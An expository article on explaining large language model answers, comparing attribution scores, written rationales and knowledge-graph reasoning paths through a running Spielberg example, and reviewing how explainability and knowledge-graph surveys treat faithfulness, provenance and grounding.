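# Explaining the answers of large language models: what the surveys cover and where knowledge graphs fit

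## What an explanation of a language model's answer can be

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Many people now ask these programs questions, but the answers usually come without any record of what produced them. The field of explainability tries to supply that record. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines explainability as the ability to present a model's behavior in terms that humans can understand. The field's methods, which do not all explain the same thing, include scores on the words of a question, reasons written out in prose, and chains of facts from a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as named links between things.

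### What the model computes

The program is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths, which are numbers called weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, a training algorithm sets the weights automatically, adjusting them whenever the network makes a mistake on its training examples. A language model's basic training exercise is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text.

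To answer a question, the trained network turns the prompt into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Anyone who has the weights can repeat this arithmetic exactly, but it is hard to interpret. The largest version of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights, and none of them is labeled "Spielberg's nationality" or anything similar. Researchers can trace parts of the computation, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood".

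*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term parametric memory, also known as parametric knowledge, for the facts and associations that training encodes implicitly in a model's weights and that the model can use without any outside source. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of models that write code, gives a practical definition: a model's parametric knowledge on a query is whatever it outputs when given the query without any context.

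### One question and six facts

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) works through one example in detail, the question "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor ..." A toy graph of six facts is enough to answer it.

| Entity | Relation | Entity |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor Oscar | winner | Colin Firth |
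| Best Actor Oscar | winner | Daniel Day-Lewis |
| Colin Firth | worked with | Tom Hooper |
| Daniel Day-Lewis | worked with | Steven Spielberg |
| Tom Hooper | nationality | British |
| Steven Spielberg | nationality | American |

Each row is a triple: an entity, a relation and a second entity. A knowledge graph is a set of such triples, and Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ProgRAG*, write it as

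$$G = \{(e, r, e') \mid e, e' \in E,\ r \in R\},$$

where $E$ is the set of entities and $R$ the set of relations. A reasoning path is a sequence of triples in which each one begins where the last one ended, leading from an entity in the question to an answer.

Liu and colleagues split the work in two. A search starts at "Best Actor Oscar" and follows "winner" and then "worked with", which yields the candidates Hooper and Spielberg. A check then follows "nationality" from each candidate and keeps those who reach "American". The answer is the overlap:

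$$\{\text{Hooper}, \text{Spielberg}\} \cap \{\text{Spielberg}\} = \{\text{Spielberg}\}.$$

The split matters because many systems search the graph for candidates and then rely on the model's parametric knowledge to check them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly takes Hooper for an American and so keeps him in the answer. A reader with access to the graph can catch that error by looking up one triple. Researchers use the term "grounding" for tying an answer to external facts that a reader can look up.

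### Three explanations of "Spielberg"

Suppose a model answers "Steven Spielberg", correctly, and a user asks why.

One reply is a set of attribution scores, numbers that state how much each word of the prompt contributed to the output. The simplest way to get them is to delete one word at a time and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

$$R(x_i) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } x_i).$$

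In an example with invented numbers, the model gives "Steven Spielberg" a probability of 0.60 on the full question and 0.35 without "American", so "American" scores 0.25. Deleting "Best" might lower the probability by only 0.02, since "Actor Oscar" still identifies the prize, even if the whole phrase "Best Actor Oscar" matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues point out this weakness of deletion, which treats correlated words as independent. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of words or pairs of phrases.

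An explanation can also be a written rationale, such as "Steven Spielberg is an American director. He worked with Daniel Day-Lewis, who won the Oscar for Best Actor." If the model writes out its steps before it gives the answer, the text is called a chain of thought. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) shows highlighted words, a rationale and a chain of thought side by side for a single fact-checking verdict. Unlike highlights, which only mark words in the input, a rationale can bring in outside facts.

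The remaining reply is a path through the graph, with the nationality check at its end:

Best Actor Oscar → *winner* → Daniel Day-Lewis → *worked with* → Steven Spielberg → *nationality* → American

A skeptical reader can check every arrow here against the database. The scores and the prose don't allow this, because the scores contain no facts about Spielberg and the prose doesn't include references to where its facts are recorded.

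All of these are local explanations, because they concern one answer to one input. A global explanation describes what a model knows or does in general, such as how reliably it recalls the nationality of film directors. Explanations can also be post-hoc or built-in. A separate procedure produces a post-hoc explanation for a finished answer, whereas a built-in explanation is part of how the system computes the answer.

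### Cause, support and origin

The question "Why Spielberg?" is ambiguous. The user may want to know which parts of the prompt and of the computation caused the model to produce this name and not Hooper's. The user may instead want a justification, meaning facts that make the answer correct, whether or not the model used them. Or the user may want the answer's provenance, which is a record of whether the information came from training text, a document in the prompt or a triple in a graph.

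Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, found that two research communities use "attribution" for different things. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support an output, while contributive attribution finds the training data that influenced the model to produce it. In their running example, a model outputs 3,475 kilometers as the diameter of the moon. An astronomy page with the same figure corroborates the output even if the page was never in the training data. Conversely, methods that trace influence sometimes flag training texts whose content is unrelated to the output. Contributive attribution covers cause and origin together, because an influential training document is both. With a knowledge graph, it helps to separate them, because the triple on Spielberg's nationality has its own origin, perhaps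 an encyclopedia entry, which is the same whether or not any model ever reads the triple.

Support is much easier to check than either of the others, so researchers often check it instead. The question-answering system in *KG-TRACES* (2025) labels the origin of each reasoning step, as either taken from the graph or inferred. To test the labels, its developers gave a second language model the supplied paths and the unlabeled reasoning for 300 questions, and had it judge whether the paths supported each claim. This doesn't establish a claim's origin, because a claim can agree with a supplied path and still have come from the model's weights.

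Even when a path exists, it does not always support the conclusion someone draws from it. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define reasoning paths with an example in which Alice is married to Bob and Bob is the father of Charlie, so one could reason that Alice is Charlie's mother. But both triples may be true while Charlie's mother is someone else.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against mixing the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge forms a false belief about how the model reached its prediction,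 and that belief has legal consequences. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need one. Because an explanation simplifies what it explains, it will fail on some inputs, so they call for grading faithfulness by how far one can rely on the explanation for a given model and task.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes faithfulness from providing a correct argument for the task at hand, because the correct argument exists independently of how the model decided. The chain of true facts from the Best Actor Oscar to Spielberg is a correct argument of this kind, and it existed before anyone asked the model anything.

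### A valid path beside an answer from memory

Two runs of the running example can produce the same output for different reasons. In both, the prompt contains the question and the six triples, and the model outputs "Steven Spielberg" along with the path. In the reading run, the model uses the triples to produce the answer, and without them it would have produced another name or none. In the recall run, the weights already link Spielberg to Oscar-winning actors and to the United States, so the model would have produced his name with no graph in the prompt. The path is then only a string of supplied facts that fits the name. In both runs, the path exists in the graph, its conclusion is true and it justifies the answer, but it describes what caused the answer only in the reading run.

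Both runs have graph validity, meaning that every step of the stated path exists in the graph. Much of the literature on knowledge graphs calls this "faithful". Luo and colleagues, for example, explicitly count reasoning as faithful if the generated path can be found in the graph. Their system guarantees this by blocking every token that would leave the graph while the model writes the path, so 100% of correctly answered questions have a valid path. Without the block, that share fell to 48.1% on a benchmark of complex questions, while the rate of correct answers barely changed. This is good evidence that models often give correct answers alongside invented paths. It doesn't show whether valid paths influence the answers, because the system lifts the block once the path is complete, and the model can then follow the path or depart from it when writing its answer.

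In one of their own cases, the unconstrained model was asked where the football player JaMarcus Russell is from. It wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct, so the answer cannot have come from that path. With the constraint on, both the path and the answer gave "Mobile". The explanation is now true and checkable, which is useful, but the output alone cannot show whether the model took the answer from the path this time or produced it as it had before.

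Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini on WebQSP, a standard set of 1,639 test questions, without access to any graph. It reached an F1 score of 47.7 out of 100, where F1 balances the share of returned answers that are right against the share of right answers that are returned. The same run scored zero on their own measure of grounding, as any run without a graph must. So the model may be able to recall, without the graph, a good part of what a graph-based system gets right on such questions.

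The same problem is better documented for text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents, places them in the prompt and has the model cite them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Asked "What is the capital of Germany?", a model may answer "Berlin" from its weights and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalization. For a citation to be faithful, they require that the document was retrieved, that it supports the statement, and that it had a causal effect on the statement. The same conditions can be applied to a path. A path that is valid in the graph meets the first, a careful reader can check the second, and testing the third requires an experiment.

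Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran one such experiment on a model with 7 billion weights. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into another passage in the prompt, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of citations followed the planted words; on a set based on other web pages, about 3% did. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57%, with a different model and without the control for unplanted text that Khan and Bhuyan added. If copying four words into another passage can change a citation, that citation is poor evidence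 of where the answer came from. The test does not prove that the answer came from memory, since the model may have used the Ledger article both times.

We have to change the graph to tell the reading run from the recall run. If we swap the two nationality triples, so that Hooper becomes American and Spielberg British, a model that relies on the triples should answer "Tom Hooper", while one that relies on its weights will still answer "Steven Spielberg". The result probably depends on the kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, calls such a clash between prompt and weights a context-memory conflict. In the experiments it describes, the best predictor that supplied text would fail to change a model's answer was whether the fact changes over time or is disputed, which was a better predictor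 than the fact's popularity. A director's nationality rarely changes, so a model that follows the swapped triples for Hooper and Spielberg might still rely on its weights for the name of a current head of government.

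## What the literature surveys cover and where they place knowledge graphs

Researchers who explain language models and researchers who connect them to knowledge graphs mostly write separate surveys. The explainability surveys classify methods for finding out what a model did with its input. The graph surveys classify ways to supply a model with facts, and list explanation among the benefits. A path in a knowledge graph, such as one from the Best Actor Oscar to Steven Spielberg, could appear in either kind of survey, depending on what the authors think it explains.

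### Surveys that begin with the model

Zhao and colleagues divide their survey, which circulated in 2023 and was formally published in 2024, first by the two ways developers used language models at the time, because what there is to explain differs between them. In the older way, fine-tuning, developers took a model of up to about a billion weights, such as Google's BERT, and trained it further on labeled examples of a single task. In the newer way, prompting, they give a much larger model instructions in ordinary text, with no extra training for the task. With a fine-tuned model, researchers want to know what general training taught it about language and what the extra training added. With a prompted model, they ask how it uses what it learned earlier, and with a chat assistant, how it learned to hold an open-ended conversation.

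In each half, Zhao and colleagues separate local from global explanations. They sort the local explanations for fine-tuned models into four families: attribution scores, attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how much each token draws on the others), examples such as a slightly changed input that flips the output, and explanations in ordinary language. In all four, the explanation comes from the model and its input. None of the four is specifically for documents or triples that a system fetched from elsewhere.

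*From Understanding to Utilization* (Luo and Specia, 2024) has a narrower scope, covering pre-trained base models. It reviews the methods first and then how people use the results. Like Zhao and colleagues, Luo and Specia warn that SHAP, a popular scoring method from 2017, becomes impractical for large models. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Deleting one word at a time takes one run of the model per word, but exact SHAP needs a number of runs that doubles with every added word, so a twenty-word prompt would take about a million. Approximations reduce this number. In making the case for their own survey, Wu and colleagues also call Luo and Specia's survey "light-weight" and say it gives too little room to explanations from training examples and to prompts that make a model write out its reasoning.

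In June 2025, *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changed the top-level division again, sorting methods by network architecture. Encoder-only models such as BERT take in a whole text at once and suit tasks like classification. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 generate text token by token, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two for tasks like translation. In September, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), a partly different group of coauthors, published a reworked version under the same main title.

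Each version has a table of 24 methods, labeled as local or global and as "post-hoc" or "prompt-time". A prompt-time method produces its explanation while the model is answering. The June table has 19 post-hoc methods and the September table has 20; nearly all the others have the model write out reasons or steps. The prompt-time label describes only when the explanation appears. It doesn't mean the explanation is built-in, because a chain of thought that comes before the answer may still have no influence on it.

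Neither table includes a method that ties answers to a knowledge graph. The closest entry is TextGenSHAP, an attribution method for answers drawn from retrieved documents. It treats the documents as input and scores how much they contributed to the answer, whereas other systems use such documents to support the answer.

The labels in such tables are not always reliable. ACDC, which searches a network for the parts responsible for a behavior, and attention head masking, which switches off some of those parts, both moved from local to global between June and September. The model listed for SEA-CoT, a chain-of-thought method, changed from GPT-3.5 to LLaMA-2. Someone choosing a method should therefore check the original papers. The models are also old. The newest in the September table are LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023.

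### Retrieved facts as a way to improve the answer

Wu and colleagues organize their survey around use. Of the ten strategies they describe, seven use explanations to improve language models and three use language models to improve explanations. Retrieval is one of the seven, under the heading "LLM Enhancement via Knowledge-Augmented Prompting". The survey lists its usual advantages for answer quality, which are fewer invented facts, more current information and better coverage of specialist fields.

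The text under that heading goes further than the heading does. Wu and colleagues write a retrieval system as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $z$ a piece of retrieved knowledge. The factor $p(z \mid x)$ belongs to the retriever and $p(y \mid x, z)$ to the language model. An ordinary model goes from $x$ to $y$ in one opaque step, whereas here a person can read $z$. Wu and colleagues call $z$ a "justification or rationale" for the result, and they also suggest that it could explain how the output came about.

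Like the graph paths in the running example, $z$ can justify an answer without causing it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the six triples about Spielberg and Hooper raise the probability of "Steven Spielberg" only from 0.60 to 0.62. The triples then account for very little of the probability that the model gives this answer. If they raised it from 0.10 to 0.90, they would account for most of it.

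One of the open challenges Wu and colleagues list is whether $z$ really serves as an explanation of the output. They concede that there is "no surefire way" to make a model use the knowledge in its prompt consistently, and add that retrievers often return a lot of redundant text, which makes the system harder to interpret. "Enhancement" is therefore the safer label for retrieval, and the claim that $z$ explains the output needs evidence beyond the formula.

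Their section on retrieval does not mention knowledge graphs. A method called Graph of Thoughts appears in their section on written reasoning, but it has little in common with knowledge graphs. It arranges the model's own statements as a network of nodes and links, which gives a reader a clearer layout of what the model wrote but no outside record to check it against.

### Surveys that begin with the system

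Surveys of model explanations have no obvious category for graph queries, partly because a query runs outside the language model. In *From Models to Systems*, Roth, Edwards and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations have to address the whole system instead of the model alone. Language models now work inside larger systems that call on tools such as retrieval and code interpreters, and methods designed for a single model miss much of what such a system does. Roth and colleagues want explanations to cover which tools a system used, how it used them, and how the traces of their execution "causally influence system behavior".

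A graph lookup fits this description well, since the query and the returned triples are such a trace. The requirement of causal influence is harder to meet. We can verify from a log that the system fetched Spielberg's nationality before it answered, but the log would be the same in the recall run, where the model would have named Spielberg without the lookup.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, make a similar case about agents, meaning systems that plan, use tools and keep a memory over many steps. They compare 13 earlier surveys. Nine cover explainability or interpretability but not agents, and the other four cover agents but do not treat explainability as a separate topic. The survey by Roth and colleagues, published less than a month before theirs, is not among the 13. Their taxonomy is organized around five questions: what to make visible, why, by what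 means, at what stage and for whom. The things to make visible include tool inputs and outputs, such as database queries.

For graph paths, the most useful feature of this taxonomy is that it separates faithfulness from auditability. An explanation is auditable if others can verify where its evidence came from, so a graph path may be highly auditable without being faithful. Raza and colleagues propose that agents store a "Minimal Explanation Packet" with each outcome, containing a summary of the plan, the tool inputs and outputs, digital fingerprints of the evidence and some fairness measures. This audit record is only a specification for now, as they have not tested it on a deployed system or with users.

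### Surveys of graphs that promise explanation

In *From Symbolic to Neural and Back*, Škrlj, Koloski and colleagues (2025) divide their field into systems where graphs support language models, systems where language models build and extend graphs, and systems that do both in a loop. They discuss explanation under the first group, where they claim that the combination improves interpretability by offering "traceable reasoning paths through the underlying KG". They cite no experiment for this. The last of their seven open problems is how to make the reasoning paths of these hybrid systems "transparent and traceable".

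Explainability can be both a benefit and an open problem, because anyone can trace the part of a path that lies in the graph, while what the neural network does with that part remains obscure. The survey would be clearer if it distinguished the two. When Škrlj and colleagues describe a system that forces every reasoning step to follow the graph, they call the result "faithful", again in the sense of graph validity. They also compare four earlier surveys on ten topics, from entity linking to factual accuracy, but do not include explainability.

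The surveys warn that when a language model helps to fill a graph, its mistakes can enter the graph as triples. This matters for judging whether a path supports an answer, as well as for judging what caused the answer. A person who checks a path in such a graph may be checking one model's output against another's.

Yadav, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *External Knowledge Integration in Large Language Models*, reviewed 184 works from 2019 to 2025, 59% of them peer-reviewed. They sort methods by whether the knowledge is stored in the model's weights or outside the model, and rate the two groups on several points. Knowledge in the weights gets "low explainability", because training turns it into numbers whose provenance is hard to trace, while outside knowledge gets "high transparency", because a reader can trace its provenance. These ratings are fair as ratings of provenance. Yadav and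 colleagues call for future research on the step from the facts to the answer, where knowledge enters the model's decision-making.

Their division also puts knowledge graphs on both sides. When developers place triples in the prompt, the reader can look them up. Other developers train small add-on modules on a graph's content, which stores the facts in weights and leaves no path to show the reader. Yadav and colleagues describe one such system, KG-Adapter. Its developers had found that a model with graph facts in its prompt may still rely too much on its prior knowledge. So at least some developers chose to give up the visible path because the model did not reliably follow it.

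| Survey | Sorting axis | Families covered | Families missing | Place given to knowledge graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Fine-tuned or prompted models, then local or global | Attribution scores, attention, examples, ordinary language; probing for global explanations | Outside evidence, among the local families | No family among the local methods |
| Luo and Specia | Methods, then uses of the results | Methods for pre-trained base models | Training examples and explainable prompts, in the view of Wu and colleagues | Outside the stated scope |
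| Wu and colleagues | Explanations that help models, or models that help explanations | Attribution, model components, training examples, written reasoning, retrieval | Graph paths, in the section on retrieval | Unnamed; retrieved knowledge counts as enhancement and also as "justification" |
| Palikhe and colleagues (June), Palikhe and colleagues (September) | Network architecture | Attribution, probing, attention, internal mechanisms, written reasoning | Graph grounding and records of tool use, in the tables of methods | None of the 24 methods in either table |
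| Roth and colleagues | Single models or systems with tools | Existing methods, tool use, execution traces | Graph-specific methods, in the stated scope | Indirect, through retrieval as a tool |
| Raza and colleagues | What, why, how, when and for whom | Built-in traces, post-hoc methods, internal mechanisms, logs and provenance | A separate category for graph grounding | Indirect, through database queries |
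| Škrlj and colleagues | Which technology helps the other | Graph facts in prompts, graph-guided reasoning, graph construction | Methods for explaining the model itself | Source of traceable paths |
| Yadav and colleagues | Knowledge in weights or outside | Training, editing, prompting, graphs, retrieval, tools | Methods for explaining the model itself | Outside source with traceable provenance |

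None of the explainability taxonomies from 2023 to 2025 has graph grounding as a main branch. The two from 2026 have a place for it, but only as one of many kinds of tool use. The surveys that present paths as explanations are mainly the graph surveys, and they do so on the grounds that people can read and trace a path.

This pattern shows only how researchers divide up their subject. Researchers who work on graphs often publish under "question answering", and a search for explainability may miss their papers, so a survey may have no category for graph paths even if they do explain answers. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own keyword search. A survey may also list a benefit that no one has measured.

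### How often researchers test explanations, and what people use

A taxonomy also doesn't show how common testing is. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) counted how often it is done. They use an analysis of papers and a questionnaire to argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, producing methods before settling what an explanation is for and how to recognize a good one.

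Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts of three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for the words "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models and to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each one. They date the 617 selected papers to 2023 and 2024, although one of the six conference editions in their results is ICLR 2025. As a check on other fields, they ran the same procedure on 108 papers from ACL 2025, a language research conference, and 79 from a computer vision conference.

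| What the paper claims | Three machine-learning conferences | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A new method as its main contribution | 77% | 66% |
| A formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% | 4% |
| Experiments on faithfulness | 56% | 55% |
| A study with human users | 11% | 20% |
| Post-hoc explanation as the main subject | 25% | 31% |
| Models interpretable by construction as the main subject | 50% | 30% |
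| Attribution scores as the main subject | 18% | 9% |
| Internal mechanisms as the main subject | 19% | 27% |

More than half of the papers claim to test faithfulness, but only about one in nine papers at the machine-learning conferences formally defines what it is trying to achieve. This matters because faithfulness tests do not all measure the same thing. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that one method can pass some tests and fail others, so researchers can disagree about whether it is faithful. About 20% of the papers present themselves as mainly theoretical, but Moshkovitz and colleagues found that the theory usually dealt with side issues.

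The figures describe what papers claim, and some of the language model's labels are wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 70% and 96%. They made little more than one check per question, which is too few to show whether the model was reliable on any particular question. Errors at this rate are unlikely to change the finding that most papers propose new methods. They matter more for the 11% figures, because a few wrong "yes" answers among the many papers without a user study or a definition would change such a small share considerably. The averages also give each conference edition equal weight, although ICML 2023 contributed around 38 papers and ICLR 2025 around 163. Weighting by size changes the main results by only about a percentage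 point.

None of the twenty questions is about retrieval or knowledge graphs, so any graph papers among the 617 are counted under other categories. The search would have found a paper that calls its paths "faithful" or "traceable" only if the abstract also contained one of the four keywords. The analysis therefore describes practices in the explainability field and gives no separate figures for graph grounding.

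Forty-three researchers and practitioners answered the questionnaire, each describing a recent project. Nine had used only models interpretable by design. Moshkovitz and colleagues base their main figures on the other 34, all of whom had used post-hoc methods. Of these, 70.6% (24 people) had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. Only 11.8% had used methods that examine a model's internal mechanisms.

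Compared with the 18% of papers on attribution, the 70.6% suggests that practice and research have diverged, although the two numbers are not directly comparable. A paper counts only if attribution is its main subject, while respondents could tick more than one family. A well-established tool can also be widely used without needing many new papers. Respondents' reasons for choosing a method are consistent with a gap, as 52.9% mentioned that it was easy to implement or well documented and 47.1% that it was popular, but only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

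More worryingly, 44.1% of the group of 34 said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight people had not evaluated correctness, and five of these expected the explanations to be correct because they matched what they already believed. These five treated plausibility as a sign of faithfulness, the mistake Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. Another 44.1% compared explanations with expert knowledge. This can show whether an explanation agrees with what experts know, but not whether it describes how the model reached its answer, because a model can reach an answer in a way that no expert would.

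Even so, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly and 32.4% moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, and they cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. About 70% of the 34 respondents worked in academia, so the results are weak evidence about companies. Among the nine people who used only interpretable models, seven reported significant help. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that explanations from such models are faithful by design, which would spare users from having to check. Nine answers are too few to show that this was the reason, and the paper acknowledges that no one knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable in this way. A system that combines a language model with a graph is at best partly interpretable, because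 users can inspect its graph but not its language model.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider several objections to their call for foundations, including that existing methods may be too poor to build a theory on and that quick experiments may help practitioners sooner. The most interesting objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with theory coming later. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions got measurably better, and that explainability has no such signal. This reply is persuasive up to a point, but it is a more direct argument for better measurement than for formal definitions.

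Their checklist for future papers includes making claims that an experiment could refute, such as "The answer changes when the path changes." "The system offers traceable paths" hardly qualifies, because it holds for any system that prints valid paths. Moshkovitz and colleagues make an exception to the demand for faithfulness for users who only want to know whether to rely on one particular answer. If a user only needs to know whether Spielberg is a correct answer, a path whose triples are correct may be enough, regardless of where the model got the name.

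## Explanation added afterwards and explanation built in: definitions and arguments

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure and a built-in one from the system's own computation, but this distinction leaves some cases unclear. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as built-in, or "intrinsic", if its readable components are part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing a component directly changes the output. By that standard, highlighted words are a post-hoc explanation, because editing the highlights doesn't change the answer.

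### Deleting words and measuring slopes

Leave-one-out, the method that deleted "American" from the question and watched the probability fall, has a practical flaw. Deleting "who" from "actors who won the Best Actor Oscar" leaves broken English, and the probability of "Spielberg" may drop only because the model rarely met such sentences in training. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose a variant that keeps the sentence whole. They average over every token that could stand in the gap, weighting each one by how likely the model finds it there. The score of token $i$ is

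$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{i \to w})},$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the prompt with a gap at position $i$ and $x_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in the gap.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "American" in the gap before "directors", and 0.25 each to "British" and "French". With these words in the gap, it gives "Spielberg" probabilities of 0.60, 0.04 and 0.02 respectively. The weighted average is 0.315, so the score of "American" is $\log(0.60/0.315)$, about 0.64. Calculating the average exactly requires running the model once for every token in the vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on eight models and seven prompts, and they say that it describes the statistics of the model's text, not how the model decides.

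Anyone with access to the weights can use gradients instead, which give a score for every token from one forward and one backward pass through the network. A gradient is a slope that measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which can change slightly even though a word can't.

A slope describes only the effect of small changes around the current input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, that people usually want to know what would happen if a word were absent, which is a large change. As a toy example, let $a$ run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word fully present), and let the model's score for "Spielberg" be $f(a) = 2a - a^2$. Adding the word raises the score from 0 to 1, but the slope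 is $2 - 2a$, which is zero at $a = 1$, so a plain gradient would make the word look irrelevant.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slope over the whole journey from absent to present:

$$\phi_i = (T_i - B)^{\top} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial T_i}\bigg|_{B + a(T - B)} da.$$

Here $T_i$ is the token's embedding, $B$ is a baseline embedding that represents the absence of a word, and $\ell_y$ is the logit of token $y$, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. In the toy case the average slope is 1, which is correct. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Taking the slope at the end of each step gives 0.75 with four steps and 0.98 with fifty. When all the embeddings change from baseline to actual value together, the tokens' scores add up to the total change in the logit.

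The explanation then depends on the baseline. Programmers often use a list of zeros or a padding symbol, but Madsen and colleagues object that an ordinary model never learned to treat either as missing input.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared three explanation methods on a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and rated integrated gradients as highly faithful. However, its criterion was whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. A model that used the wrong words could still pass this test.

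### Sharing credit between two facts

The same methods can score facts in a prompt. Suppose a system may add either or both of these to the Oscar question:

- Fact A: Daniel Day-Lewis worked with Steven Spielberg.
- Fact B: Steven Spielberg is American.

With invented numbers, the model's probability for "Spielberg" is as follows.

| Facts in the prompt | Probability of "Spielberg" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
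| A only | 0.60 |
| B only | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.90 |

Leave-one-out starts from the full prompt. Removing A lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50, so A scores 0.40. Removing B lowers it to 0.60, so B scores 0.30. The scores add up to 0.70, although the two facts together raised the probability by only 0.50.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids this. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes on arrival. If A comes first it adds 0.20 (from 0.40 to 0.60), and if it comes second it adds 0.40 (from 0.50 to 0.90), for an average of 0.30. B adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, for an average of 0.20. These sum to 0.50, the actual gain. For a set $N$ of $n$ facts, with $v(S)$ as the probability when only the facts in $S$ are present, the general formula is

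$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Leave-one-out and Shapley give different scores because the two facts have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. A alone adds 0.20, B alone adds 0.10, and a further 0.20 appears only when both are present. Leave-one-out includes all of this joint effect in both A's score and B's, whereas Shapley splits it equally between them.

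When facts duplicate each other, leave-one-out gives them too little credit instead of too much. If the probability were 0.90 with A alone, with B alone and with both, removing either one would change nothing, and both would score zero. Shapley would give them 0.25 each. Knowledge graphs often contain several routes to the same answer, so this case is likely to be common.

Both calculations are correct. Removing fact A lowers the model's probability by 0.40, which is the number someone needs when deciding whether to drop that fact. The Shapley value of 0.30 measures a fair share, and no single run of the model produces it.

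Neither method explains the first row of the table, where the model gives "Spielberg" a probability of 0.40 with no facts. That probability comes from the question and the weights, and Shapley values divide only the probability that the facts add. A chart showing only "A: 0.30, B: 0.20" would leave a reader thinking the facts had produced the answer, when the model gave it 0.40 of the final 0.90 without them. If no other name scored above 0.40, Spielberg would have been the model's most likely answer anyway.

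The baseline of 0.40 measures what the model can do without the facts, not the share that memory contributed to the final answer. When the model is given the facts, it may rely less on its weights, or it may need those weights to interpret the facts.

### Looking inside the network

Methods that score words and facts use only the network's inputs and outputs. Other post-hoc methods examine its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the network computes for each token while producing an output.

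A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on those numbers. To find out whether a model represents nationality, a researcher could collect the hidden states for several hundred directors' names, label each one "American" or "not American", and fit a linear formula that predicts the label from the hidden state $h$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the formula also works for directors it has never met, then information about nationality is present at that point in the network. The model might still ignore it. As Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs put the distinction, a probe tests whether information can be decoded, not whether the model relies on it. So a probe could find "American" beside Spielberg's name in both the reading run and the recall run, and it could find it in a third run where nationality played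 no part.

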